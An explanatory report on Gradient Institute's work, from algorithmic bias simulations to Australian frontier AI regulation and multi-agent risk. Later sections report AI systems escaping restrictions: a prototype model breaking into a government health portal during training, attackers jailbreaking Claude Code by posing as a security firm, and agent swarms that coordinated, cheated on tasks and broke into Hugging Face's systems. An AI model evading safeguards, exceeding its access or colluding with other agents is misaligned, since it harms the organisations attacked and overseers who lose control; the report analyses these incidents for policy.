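# Gradient Institute's public commentary on AI risk and ethics

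## What is Gradient Institute, and how does it explain algorithmic bias?

Gradient Institute is an independent nonprofit in Sydney that researches the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and advises governments, companies and community groups on avoiding them. Australian Manufacturing reported that Data61 (the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO), the insurer IAG and the University of Sydney founded it in December 2018.

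Two co-founders do most of Gradient Institute's public speaking. Bill Simpson-Young, the chief executive, led a team of 100 engineers, data scientists and designers at Data61 until 2018, according to Sydney Business Insights' *Bill Simpson-Young*. Tiberio Caetano, the chief scientist, is a machine-learning researcher. He earlier co-founded Ambiata, where he led the design of automated decision systems for insurers, banks and retailers, according to Gradient Institute's *Tiberio Caetano*. They and their colleagues give public talks and write for the institute's website, The Conversation (a site where academics address general readers) and joint reports with public bodies.

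Most of Gradient Institute's writing before 2023 concerns machine learning. A programmer here supplies a file of past cases and a goal, rather than writing the rules as in ordinary software. Each case contains some facts about a person (the features) and a recorded result (the label), and the goal might be to predict the label with as few errors as possible. During training, the computer adjusts the weight of each feature until its predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible. The resulting model can then score new people. The institute's first blog post, which Data61 reprinted in Gradient Institute's *A powerful genie* (2019), compares a machine learning system to a genie that is powerful and obedient but indifferent to anything outside the literal wish.

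### From past decisions to biased predictions

Caetano and Simpson-Young gave the best-known statement of the institute's early position in *5 ways to help prevent AI from deepening social inequality*. The Conversation published the article in January 2021 under the headline "Artificial intelligence can deepen social inequality". The article discusses algorithmic bias, in which an automated system makes systematic errors that unfairly disadvantage a group of people.

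Their example is a bank that trains a model on its own earlier loan decisions and whatever else it knows about its customers. The model compares a new applicant's finances, job history and demographic details with those of earlier applicants, and predicts whether the new one will repay. If the loan managers who made the earlier decisions had unconscious prejudices, and turned away members of a minority group who would have repaid, the record holds too many refusals for that group. A model that fits the record well reproduces this pattern and underestimates the group's ability to repay. Bias can also arise without prejudice, if the bank has so few records for a group that the model predicts badly for its members.

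Caetano and Simpson-Young argue that a person can review and correct a mistake, whereas a model repeats the same error every time it processes the same data. They also point out that this consistency helps regulators and consumer groups find the pattern. The bank therefore risks fines, and it loses good customers to its competitors.

### The simulated electricity retailer

The article popularises a longer technical paper, *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020). The paper simulates an electricity retailer that decides which applicants to offer a cheap, market-competitive contract. Gradient Institute led the technical work, and the Australian Human Rights Commission, a statutory body, published the paper. Caetano and Simpson-Young appear in the acknowledgements but are not among the seven authors.

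The team simulated its customers because using real records would have compromised people's privacy, and real records usually contain several biases at once, whereas a simulation lets the researcher introduce one at a time. A standard run used 10,000 customers; runs with 20,000 and 50,000 gave the same results. Each record had a yes-or-no label for whether the customer was profitable, along with features such as income. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability that the customer is profitable. Customers whose probability exceeded a threshold got an offer.

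To look for bias, the team compared groups on three measures:

- Selection parity holds if the same share of each group gets an offer.
- Equal opportunity holds if the same share of each group's suitable people gets an offer.
- Precision parity holds if, among the people who get offers, the same share of each group turns out to be suitable.

They then built five versions of the simulated world, each with a different source of unequal results, and tried a correction in each.

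| Source of the unequal results | Disadvantaged group | Correction | Accuracy for that group | Accuracy for other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real income gap, accurately recorded | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples | Lower threshold for the group | 87% → 79% | 91% → 91% |
| Outdated records | Women | Retraining on current data | 88% → 93% | 93% → 93% |
| Labels distorted by prejudiced staff | South-east Asian Australians | Removing the distortion | 93% → 94% | 94% → 94% |
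| Too few records | People under 25 | 900 more records | 87% → 90% | 94% → 95% |
| No information about age | People under 25 | Restoring age, with a model for each age group | 91% → 94% | 85% → 86% |

The case of the prejudiced staff is closest to the article's example of loan managers. Call-centre workers grant fewer payment extensions to customers with south-east Asian names or accents. Those customers collect more late fees, which makes them look less profitable in the company's data than they are, so the model selects fewer of them. But the team calculated equal opportunity and precision parity from the same distorted labels, so both measures differ between the groups by only about 1%, and a company that audited such a model against its own records would find almost nothing wrong.

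The two cases about young people show how a single measure can mislead. Where under-25s made up less than 1% of the records, they got offers 23% more often than older applicants, but suitable under-25s got offers 9% less often than suitable older people. The model made more mistakes about under-25s in both directions, accepting unsuitable applicants and rejecting suitable ones. Where the data held no information about age, the model was more accurate for under-25s than for older applicants, but it still turned away a disproportionate number of suitable young people.

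All these figures come from simulations the team designed. They show that each mechanism can operate and that a correction works when it fits the cause. They are not evidence of how often Australian companies have these problems, and Lattimore and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### The five corrections

The article gives five pieces of advice based on the simulation. The simplest is to get better data, which means more records or new kinds of information about people whom the existing data cover poorly. This costs money, and a company can rarely tell beforehand how much the new data will help. It also means gathering more personal information about people who may already face more scrutiny than most.

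Pre-processing means editing the data before training, usually to mask or delete protected attributes such as race, age, sex or disability. Anti-discrimination law restricts unequal treatment based on these attributes.

A more complex model can help where a simple one has fitted the majority's pattern to everyone. For example, a blank credit history may be a sign of past money trouble for a 50-year-old but mean nothing for a 19-year-old, and a model needs some flexibility to treat the two cases differently. But more complex models are harder to inspect and may fit chance patterns in the training data.

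Changing the prediction target means having the model predict something else. The article gives no example, but Gradient Institute's *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019), a white paper by eight authors including Caetano and Simpson-Young, contains a good one. It describes a US algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that chose patients for a special care program by predicting the future cost of their treatment. Black patients cost less to treat than equally sick white patients, probably because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm passed over too many of them. A target based on direct signs of illness would probably have reduced the bias.

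Modified thresholds are the last and most contentious of the five. An example with invented numbers shows why. A bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It earns $1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $4,000 on each default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment and approves everyone who scores 80% or more. In group A, 60 people score 90%, 20 score 70% and 20 score 50%. In group B, 30 people score 90%, 30 score 70% and 40 score 50%. The bank then lowers the threshold to 70%, but only for group B.

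| Invented example | Approved | Repay | Default | Bank's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 80% | 60 | 54 | 6 | +$30,000 |
| Group B, threshold 80% | 30 | 27 | 3 | +$15,000 |
| Group B, threshold 70%, if the scores are right | 60 | 48 | 12 | $0 |
| Group B, threshold 70%, if the 70% scores should be 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 | +$30,000 |

With the lower threshold, the bank approves 60 people from each group. If the scores are accurate, the 30 extra loans cost the bank $15,000 and leave nine more people with debts they cannot pay. The share of group B's borrowers who repay drops from 90% to 80%, so the bank gains selection parity but loses precision parity. It also refuses 20 people in group A whose scores are as good as those of people it approves in group B. But if prejudice in the old records lowered group B's middle scores from 90% to 70%, the extra loans earn the bank $15,000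 and go to people who deserved them.

The scores therefore cannot show whether a separate threshold corrects an error or provides a subsidy. The technical paper includes both cases. Lattimore and colleagues expect that a lower threshold could improve both accuracy and equality for the customers whom prejudiced staff had treated badly. The model had made no systematic error for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants, since the income gap was real, and the lower threshold reduced accuracy for that group by eight percentage points. The company would probably have to cancel some of the resulting debts and absorb the loss. The paper defends the measure on grounds of substantive equality, the principle that fair treatment sometimes requires extra help for historically disadvantaged people. That is a respectable position, but it is a decision about who should bear a cost. Caetano and Simpson-Young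 present the threshold only as a way to counteract bias and do not mention the cost.

### Masked attributes and missing outcomes

Two of the listed corrections also conflict, because a bank that has masked group membership cannot apply a threshold by group. The bank could technically use both by hiding the attribute during training and looking it up only when making a decision, but it would still be using the attribute, which defeats the usual purpose of masking. The article does not address this conflict. The technical paper handles it better, because it treats the five corrections as a toolkit from which a company tests each tool and keeps only those that suit the cause of the bias. It also comes close to dropping masking altogether, calling the removal of a protected attribute "rarely an effective approach". The paper cites exemptions in the Sex Discrimination Act and the Age Discrimination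 Act for measures that reduce disadvantage, but it leaves open whether any particular threshold would qualify.

The paper criticises masking partly because other data can stand in for the missing attribute. When the team deleted sex from the outdated records, the model put a strong negative weight on browsing history, which it had hardly used before, and gave lower scores to people who visited websites popular with women. Because browsing history is an imperfect guide to sex, the gap between the sexes shrank, but some men now lost out as well.

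Masking can also backfire. In *Ignorance isn't bliss* (2018), Reid and O'Callaghan simulated an employer that screens job applicants by experience and gender. Women were about 34% of the applicants and 27% of those the model selected. After the researchers removed gender from the data, women's share of those selected fell to 17%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. Women in the simulation had less experience on average than equally suitable men, and the original model had adjusted for that by giving a negative weight to being male. The model without gender data could not make this adjustment, so it grouped suitable women with less suitable men.

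Deleting the attribute narrowed the gap in one simulation and widened it in another. Reid and O'Callaghan conclude that the effect varies and that developers must check it. To do that, developers need to know who belongs to which group, so an organisation that never collects the attribute cannot find out whether leaving it out helped.

The public seems open to this argument. In *Breaking Taboos*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) found that many people say they prefer algorithms blind to race and gender, but that this preference weakened once the researchers raised the possibility that blindness would send more Black or female defendants to detention. However, Caetano and three of the institute's fellows argued in a 2020 paper on insurance pricing, summarised in Gradient Institute's list of articles, that an insurer can have good reasons to reject a piece of data even if it is lawful to use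 and helps predict risk.

The hardest objection to the article's argument is that Caetano and Simpson-Young conflate approval with repayment, since they describe a model that learns from past decisions and predicts repayment. A bank's records show whom the managers approved and which of those people repaid, but not whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. If the bank trains its model on approvals, the model learns to imitate the managers, including their prejudice, and the article's argument holds. But that model predicts what a manager would have decided, not whether an applicant will repay. If the bank trains on repayment, the data exclude the rejected applicants, and the effect of prejudice becomes much harder to predict. For example, if managers approved only the strongest minority applicants, the records would show that group repaying unusually well, and the model might rate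 the group too high.

The technical paper does not solve this problem, because its customers are simulated and every one has a profitability label, including those a real company would have refused. These labels let the team measure equal opportunity, which requires counting the suitable people in each group, including those rejected. A real lender would have to estimate that count from outside evidence, or lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse and see what happened. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that some of the quantities they assumed would be difficult to measure in reality.

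The institute's white paper describes a closely related problem, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that these patients were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, so few of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have withheld the treatment that had kept such patients alive. The designers noticed the problem because they could see how the model made its predictions, but inspecting the bank's model may not reveal anything wrong.

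### Wider arguments, 2018 to 2022

Gradient Institute's work on bias rests on a general claim, made most fully in the white paper, that an AI system weighs only the objectives, data and constraints its designers give it. If a bank's system could raise profits by refusing every member of a racial minority, it would do so. The white paper contrasts this with a call-centre worker who hears that a pensioner has just paid for a partner's funeral and grants an extension that the rules forbid. A simple automated system would have enforced the rule because no one had written down that exception. The claim fits the scoring models of 2019 well, but it fits today's chatbots less well because they absorb a good deal of moral convention from human writing without anyone specifying it.

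Designers who must specify a system's ethics must also express them mathematically. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible, so somebody has to choose among them. People often asked the institute who that should be, and its chief practitioner, Lachlan McCalman, addressed the question in his post *Whose ethics?* (2019). The white paper cites the post in support of consulting a wide range of people when setting a system's objectives, but leaves the final balance to those responsible for deploying the system. In 2022 the institute and the Minderoo Foundation released software to help such decision-makers weigh objectives against one another without machine learning expertise.

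The white paper was cautious about regulation. It argued that because AI is a general-purpose technology like software, governments should regulate its uses and strengthen the regulators that already oversee each industry. Caetano and Simpson-Young went further in 2023, when they addressed the most powerful models.

Caetano discussed fairness in Gradient Institute's *Three habits to cultivate when converting ethical AI principles*, a 2020 article for the blog of the OECD's network of AI experts. He had seen organisations narrow the gap between groups by making their systems less accurate for privileged people. He urged them to take on the harder task of raising accuracy for everyone else, through better data and a closer understanding of what makes those people vulnerable. The simulation published later that year supports his advice where the data were poor, since 900 extra records improved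 predictions for young people without harming older applicants. It also shows that more data cannot close a real gap in income. The technical paper's remedy for that case made predictions worse for the group it was meant to help.

By 2022 the commentary had moved beyond single decisions. In Gradient Institute's *Caution*, McCalman looked at the metaverse, the immersive digital world that Facebook's parent company Meta hoped to build from virtual reality, digital commerce, social networks and AI. He argued that each of these technologies could transform society by itself, and that their combination could affect the world so profoundly that it would be wise to plan conservatively. Unlike the work on bias, which started from mechanisms that a researcher could simulate and measure, his argument concerned a system that did not yet exist.

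## Why did its leaders call for regulation of frontier AI?

In 2023, Simpson-Young and Caetano still wanted governments to regulate the uses of systems such as the bank's loan model, but they made an exception for frontier models. These are foundation models (large, multipurpose models trained on broad data) capable enough that they could pose severe risks to public safety.

### The Pause Letter

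On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, eight days earlier. The companies were to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily. More than 30,000 people signed, according to You On AI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Simpson-Young and Caetano also signed.

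They gave their reasons in October 2023 on Tech Mirror, a podcast of the Tech Policy Design Centre, and Gradient Institute published a summary. Caetano said that few people had recognised the problems that large language models like those behind ChatGPT might cause. He had read the research, saw that colleagues he respected were worried, and concluded that the subject belonged at the centre of political debate. "It was about sounding the alarm," he said. None of the leading companies stopped training, but Simpson-Young thought the letter had drawn attention to the risks, whether or not a pause was ever practical.

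Critics objected that the letter drew attention away from present harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had together written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Within days of the letter, they wrote that it focused on hypothetical risks and overlooked exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Simpson-Young replied on the podcast, "We shouldn't let the current harms mean that we don't focus on tomorrow's harms." He pointed out that the institute was helping organisations apply Australia's AI ethics principles while it prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. His example shows that one small organisation can work on both, but the critics were worried about public debate as a whole. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*,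 using survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The same may not be true of government budgets, because money spent on one problem is not available for another.

### The compute argument

Caetano made a more specific case in 2023 at ChatLLM23, an AI ethics conference at the University of Sydney. Gradient Institute's *Watch for ‘bad actors’ in AI power struggle, regulators urged* reproduces the Australian Financial Review's report of his talk. The argument has four steps:

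1. More computing power (compute) makes ordinary software run faster, but in training a language model it also produces qualitatively new capabilities.
2. The other ingredients are easy to get, since the algorithms are known and the internet supplies the data for free.
3. Anyone with about $100 million can therefore build a powerful system, including a "bad actor" who is accountable to nobody.
4. Regulators who watch only algorithms and data will miss this, so they need to govern compute as well.

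Most researchers accept that more compute has made models more capable, but they disagree about whether new abilities arrive suddenly, as the institute maintained later that year. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most of the apparent jumps to how researchers measure performance. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that is 80% reliable on each step completes the task 11% of the time, which rises to 35% at 90% reliability and 90% at 99% reliability. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored arithmetic tests with measures that give partial credit, the jumps mostly turned into smooth curves.

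In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text and found real thresholds on some tasks. Models did no better than guessing on these tasks until their text prediction had improved past a certain point, even when scoring gave partial credit.

The dispute matters less for public safety than it might seem, because an attacker usually needs the whole task done, which makes the all-or-nothing score the relevant one. But if the underlying skill improves smoothly, a developer who measures it can predict some dangerous capabilities before they appear.

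Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of word fragments it trains on, so Caetano was not quite right to say that a model's size and its compute are essentially the same thing. Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion fragments. The company's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments. Each took between 5 and 6 × 10²³ operations to train, yet Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Chinchilla did better on most tests.

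Improving methods pose a bigger difficulty. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that required $100 million of compute in 2023 would require about $4.4 million three years later, even without cheaper chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, which rivalled leading US models in late 2024, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Such savings strengthen Caetano's worry because more people can afford a dangerous system. They also weaken his remedy, because fewer of those people need enough compute for a regulator to notice.

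Caetano did not mention some obstacles, such as finding skilled engineers and buying thousands of specialised chips. Compute is attractive to regulators because few companies make these chips and large data centres are hard to hide. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a limited role for compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. That seems about right, and it is compatible with Caetano's talk, since Caetano asked only that compute be added to the regulatory mix.

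### Application risk and development risk

The institute gave its full argument on 26 July 2023, in response to a federal discussion paper on AI regulation. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023) classifies risks by where they start. Application risk arises from using AI for a particular purpose, while development risk arises when a company builds a model, before anyone uses it.

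The discussion paper had suggested sorting AI systems into tiers according to their impact, with a preset list of controls for each tier. McCalman and colleagues objected that a system can pose several kinds of risk, which a single tier cannot represent. It may be likely to discriminate unfairly but unlikely to spread misinformation, for example. The usefulness of a control also depends on the system. A lender's scoring model and a surgical robot might both be in the top tier, but a duty to explain each decision would help a rejected borrower far more than a surgical patient. Preset tiers would leave some risks uncontrolled and make companies pay for controls that achieve little. They could also duplicate existing law, and a developer might escape them by redesigning a product so that it no longer met the legal definition of AI.

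The alternative is to rely on the law that already governs each activity and amend it where necessary. This works for narrow AI, which performs one task and can make mistakes only in that task. A face recognition system, for example, may identify the wrong person.

A frontier model has no such boundary. McCalman and colleagues argue that developers do not deliberately design its capabilities, cannot foresee them and cannot be sure of finding them before release. If the model has a dangerous capability, a user's prompt may eventually bring it out. A developer could in theory allow only prompts it had already tested, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table. McCalman and colleagues conclude that developers have to deal with the danger while building the model.

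Gradient Institute's leaders compare frontier AI with other dangerous technologies. The Therapeutic Goods Administration requires trials before a medicine reaches the public, and the Gene Technology Regulator requires risk management plans before work on new genetically modified organisms begins. They argue that developers of frontier models should similarly have to show that releasing a model would not endanger public safety.

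Gene technology is a better comparison for frontier AI than medicine, because its regulator oversees the laboratory work itself. Regulators approve a medicine for stated conditions, where its benefits can outweigh known side effects, but a general-purpose model has no stated condition on which to base that judgment. Both comparisons also fail after release, when users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.

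If tests that find no problems cannot show that a model is safe, as McCalman and colleagues say, then no developer could meet the proposed burden of proof. Taken literally, it would ban all frontier models, which they say they do not want. In practice, a regulator would have to accept some remaining risk and decide how much. The submission leaves that decision to future safety standards.

It makes three recommendations:

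- The government should manage application risk through existing law, by checking that regulators apply it to AI, giving them guidance and updating it where AI creates new risks.
- Australia should lead an international response to frontier models. It should help develop safety standards and ways to verify compliance, seek agreement through a body such as the UN General Assembly, and enforce compatible rules at home.
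- A new government body with technical expertise should assist existing regulators, advise ministers and perhaps regulate frontier development itself.

The authors call for international regulation because the harms they fear, such as a pandemic or a major cyberattack, would cross national borders. They cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as precedents.

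### Evidence of dangerous capabilities

In 2023 the institute relied on early studies of chemical weapons, pathogens, cyberattacks and manipulation, and called the evidence on deception theoretical. The evidence is now much stronger, especially on cyberattacks.

Götting and colleagues (2025) tested models on practical laboratory problems in virology in *Virology Capabilities Test*. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. The test measures knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a pathogen.

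In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. The attack fits the idea of development risk, since the model already had the capability and a misleading prompt brought it out. It fits the $100 million scenario less well, because the attackers didn't need to train their own model.

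The most important Australian case came in June 2026, when a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a section of a government health statistics portal that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The model was still unreleased and had no commercial use, so the risk came from its development.

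It also went beyond what the institute had described. McCalman and colleagues were mainly concerned with capabilities that surface after release. In this case, a safety check just before release would have come too late. Compute monitoring would probably not have helped either, because OpenAI was already a known developer.

### The Senate and the Productivity Commission

Simpson-Young appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence for 45 minutes in May 2024, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024). One subject was the state of Australia's AI industry. Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* lists the institute's written answer, received in June, to Senator Tony Sheldon's question about the "Decline of Australian AI".

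That September the Australian Government (2024) opened a consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. In November the committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses that would explicitly include general-purpose models. Both plans gave more weight to development risk than the 2023 discussion paper had, but they kept the kind of broad high-risk category the institute had criticised. The Australian Government (2026) did not publish its response to the committee until March 2026.

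The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argued against the guardrails in its interim report of August 2025. Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) reproduces the report's draft recommendations. The Commission reasoned that a stable regulatory environment encourages investment in AI and that existing law should be the starting point. It wanted the government to pause the guardrails while it finished reviewing where existing law falls short. The Commission saw AI-specific rules as a last resort, for cases where regulators cannot adapt existing law and technology-neutral rules are not feasible.

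Much of the Commission's approach resembles the institute's own 2023 advice on application risk, which also began with existing law and a search for gaps. In its reply of 15 September 2025, the institute therefore accepts the Commission's principles for conventional technology, including older forms of AI such as credit scoring, but objects that the Commission applied them to every kind of AI. The institute observes that the recommendations would read the same if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport.

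The reply gives three reasons for treating advanced AI differently, drawn from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*:

- Its capabilities change at an unpredictable pace, so a review of legal gaps may be out of date when it is finished.
- It is general-purpose, so regulators cannot manage its risks one use at a time.
- Even its developers understand little of how it works internally, so regulators will struggle to assess it.

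None of these is decisive by itself, but together they make the institute's case persuasive. Doctors used general anaesthetics safely for generations without knowing how they worked, because they had learned from experience what the drugs did. That experience remained a good guide because an anaesthetic stays the same and has one purpose, whereas a new AI model can arrive within months with abilities that nobody tested in the old one.

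The Commission could fairly answer that uncertainty is also a reason not to write detailed rules, which may target the wrong thing. The institute largely agrees. It says the most urgent step is "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today" but to fund a national body that studies AI's capabilities and risks. Its position was firmer in July 2023, when McCalman and colleagues called for urgent, technology-specific regulation of frontier models. The two positions are compatible, because a rule for a handful of frontier developers is not a broad one, but the institute did not make that distinction in its reply.

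### Australian policy since 2025

The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, two months after the reply. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, federal member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) puts its budget at $30 million over four years, or $7.5 million a year, and calls for $100 million a year. She points out that the UK's institute receives 16 times as much and has gained early access to major models for safety testing, including Anthropic's Mythos. AI governance researcher Alexander Saeri said in Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* that the new body would need money for the computing resources to probe frontier systems. The $7.5 million a year seems to fall short of the "immediate and substantial" investment that Gradient Institute had, in effect, asked for.

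In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards, with legislation due in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). Ministers then listed their safety priorities, which Fraser (2026) summarises as a digital duty of care, privacy reform, and rules on workplaces, consumer risks and automated government decisions. These priorities are close to the institute's 2023 advice on application risk. A September consultation paper added safety conditions for frontier training, according to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026).

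After the Medicare breach became public, the government went further. On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and six standards, which So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
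- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and technology change.

The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and the government has yet to detail the penalties, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The AI Safety Institute would do the independent testing, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

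| Gradient Institute's advice | Australian policy by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use and update existing law for application risk (2023) | Largely adopted as an approach, with several reforms still in draft |
| Regulate the development of frontier models (2023) | Six standards announced; legislation due in early 2027 |
| Make developers show that a model is safe before release (2023) | Independent assessment, with no announced requirement for approval before release |
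| Create an expert government body (2023 and 2025) | AI Safety Institute operating on a small budget |
| Lead work towards an international agreement (2023) | A government review urged closer work with other countries |

The institute's distinction helps to locate gaps in the plan. In The Australian Independent Media Network's *Monash experts* (2026), the software researcher Chetan Arora welcomes mandatory reporting but says it reveals a breach only after it happens. He wants companies to document what each deployed agent may do unsupervised and to make it stop whenever a system denies it access. The OpenAI model was still in training, so such a rule would have to cover development as well as deployment. His colleague Geoff Webb wants the law to make clear that creators and deployers are legally responsible for what their systems do. McCalman and colleagues suggested national liability regimes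 in 2023, but the six standards do not include liability.

Australia also has limited power over companies that train their models overseas. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and she wants to attract training compute to the country. In 2023 the institute recommended an international agreement to address this problem, and Australia has made less visible progress on that than on the institute's other recommendations.

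## What does the institute now say about AI agents and trust?

The OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare portal was working as an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. An agent built on a large language model plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and plans again, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Much of Gradient Institute's recent writing is about what happens when several agents interact.

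The institute published its first long study of the subject, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues), in July 2025. It examines how a group of AI agents can fail even though each member passes its own tests. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which supported the work, quoted Caetano's summary: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." For example, one unreliable agent can derail a long process, or the whole group can settle into groupthink.

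### Monoculture

The institute launched a newsletter, Gradient Briefs, on 20 May 2026, and the first issue covers one of these failures. *Your First Gradient Brief* (2026) argues that agents built on the same foundation model, or trained on similar data, form a monoculture with shared blind spots, so adding more of them does not catch a flaw they all have. Yet people tend to take agreement among several agents checking the same work as a sign of reliability.

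In an example with invented numbers, a company has 10,000 contracts, of which 1,000 contain a serious error. Three AI reviewers read every contract. Each misses 10% of the errors and never objects to a sound contract. The company signs only contracts that all three approve.

| Invented example | Errors each reviewer misses | Errors all three miss | Signed contracts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
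| Misses are independent | 100 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Half of each reviewer's misses are shared | 100 | 50 | 0.6% |
| Misses coincide | 100 | 100 | 1.1% |

If the misses are independent, the chance that all three reviewers overlook an error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If all three reviewers miss the same errors, 100 errors get through, as many as with a single reviewer. In the middle case, about 50 would still get through even with a fourth reviewer who had the same blind spot. The company cannot tell from the approvals which of the three cases it is in.

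A longer analysis, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, by Alberto Chierici, Alistair Reid and Simon O'Callaghan, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. On a question with three wrong options, two models that erred at random would agree only a third of the time, so 60% is high. But the company can't use this figure to work out which row of the table it is in, because that depends on how often one reviewer misses an error that another has also missed. Mistakes in a test's answer key could also inflate the figure, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

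Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found that the models resemble one another, but that varying the prompts produces some diversity. Copies of a single model can also achieve a good deal together. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, a team of Claude agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. However, a research team can gain simply by dividing up the search, even if its members aren't independent, while checking work requires independence. The institute's slogan "Redundant isn't resilient" goes a little too far, since a second copy can catch a random error, although it will miss errors that come from a blind spot both copies share.

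The practical advice in *Scaling Sameness* still holds despite these qualifications. Chierici and his colleagues recommend combining AI reviewers with human review and rule-based checks, and choosing models with different training histories. Buying from two vendors may not be enough, because their models can have similar training data and methods. The common practice of using one language model to grade another has the same problem, since a model may favour reasoning in its own style. The researchers concede that diversity can make a system less efficient and less consistent.

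### The swarm

Groups of agents can also form without anyone planning them. In *When single AI agents become a swarm*, Gradient Institute describes incidents in 2026 in which agents being trained or tested at leading AI companies began to work together, although each was supposed to work alone. The largest case involved about 1,200 agents, which sent one another over 70,000 messages. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and reached its production systems. Other organisations that deploy agents one at a time can still face multi-agent risk if the agents share an environment.

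The Dwarkesh Podcast presented the episode as the rise and fall of three secret AI "civilizations" inside OpenAI. The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to this vocabulary in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. He describes an agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He originally described a swarm as just a way to keep prompts short, in which the main program hands each sub-task to a new program that reports back when it finishes. He also warns against reading plots into the models' written reasoning, because it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and a model trained on many stories about rogue AI may write similar text. He blames the companies for running these systems unsupervised and wants strict liability for the damage.

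Newport corrected the account of swarms on 1 September 2026. Details from the evaluator METR implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents, with little or no hierarchy among them. Newport thus conceded that the agents were not parts of one planned team, which is the fact the institute's argument rests on. But Newport added that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model towards cooperation, which makes the outcome less mysterious than the explainer suggests. Although nobody had told the agents to join forces, their training may have made it likely.

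Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, takes a more serious view. Ten days after Newport's correction, he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified", such as launching cyberattacks. His account is closer to Newport's than it sounds, because he describes the agents as cheating on tasks that people had assigned, so the unspecified goals could have been steps towards a specified one. A company can lose control of its agents this way whether or not they have anything like intentions.

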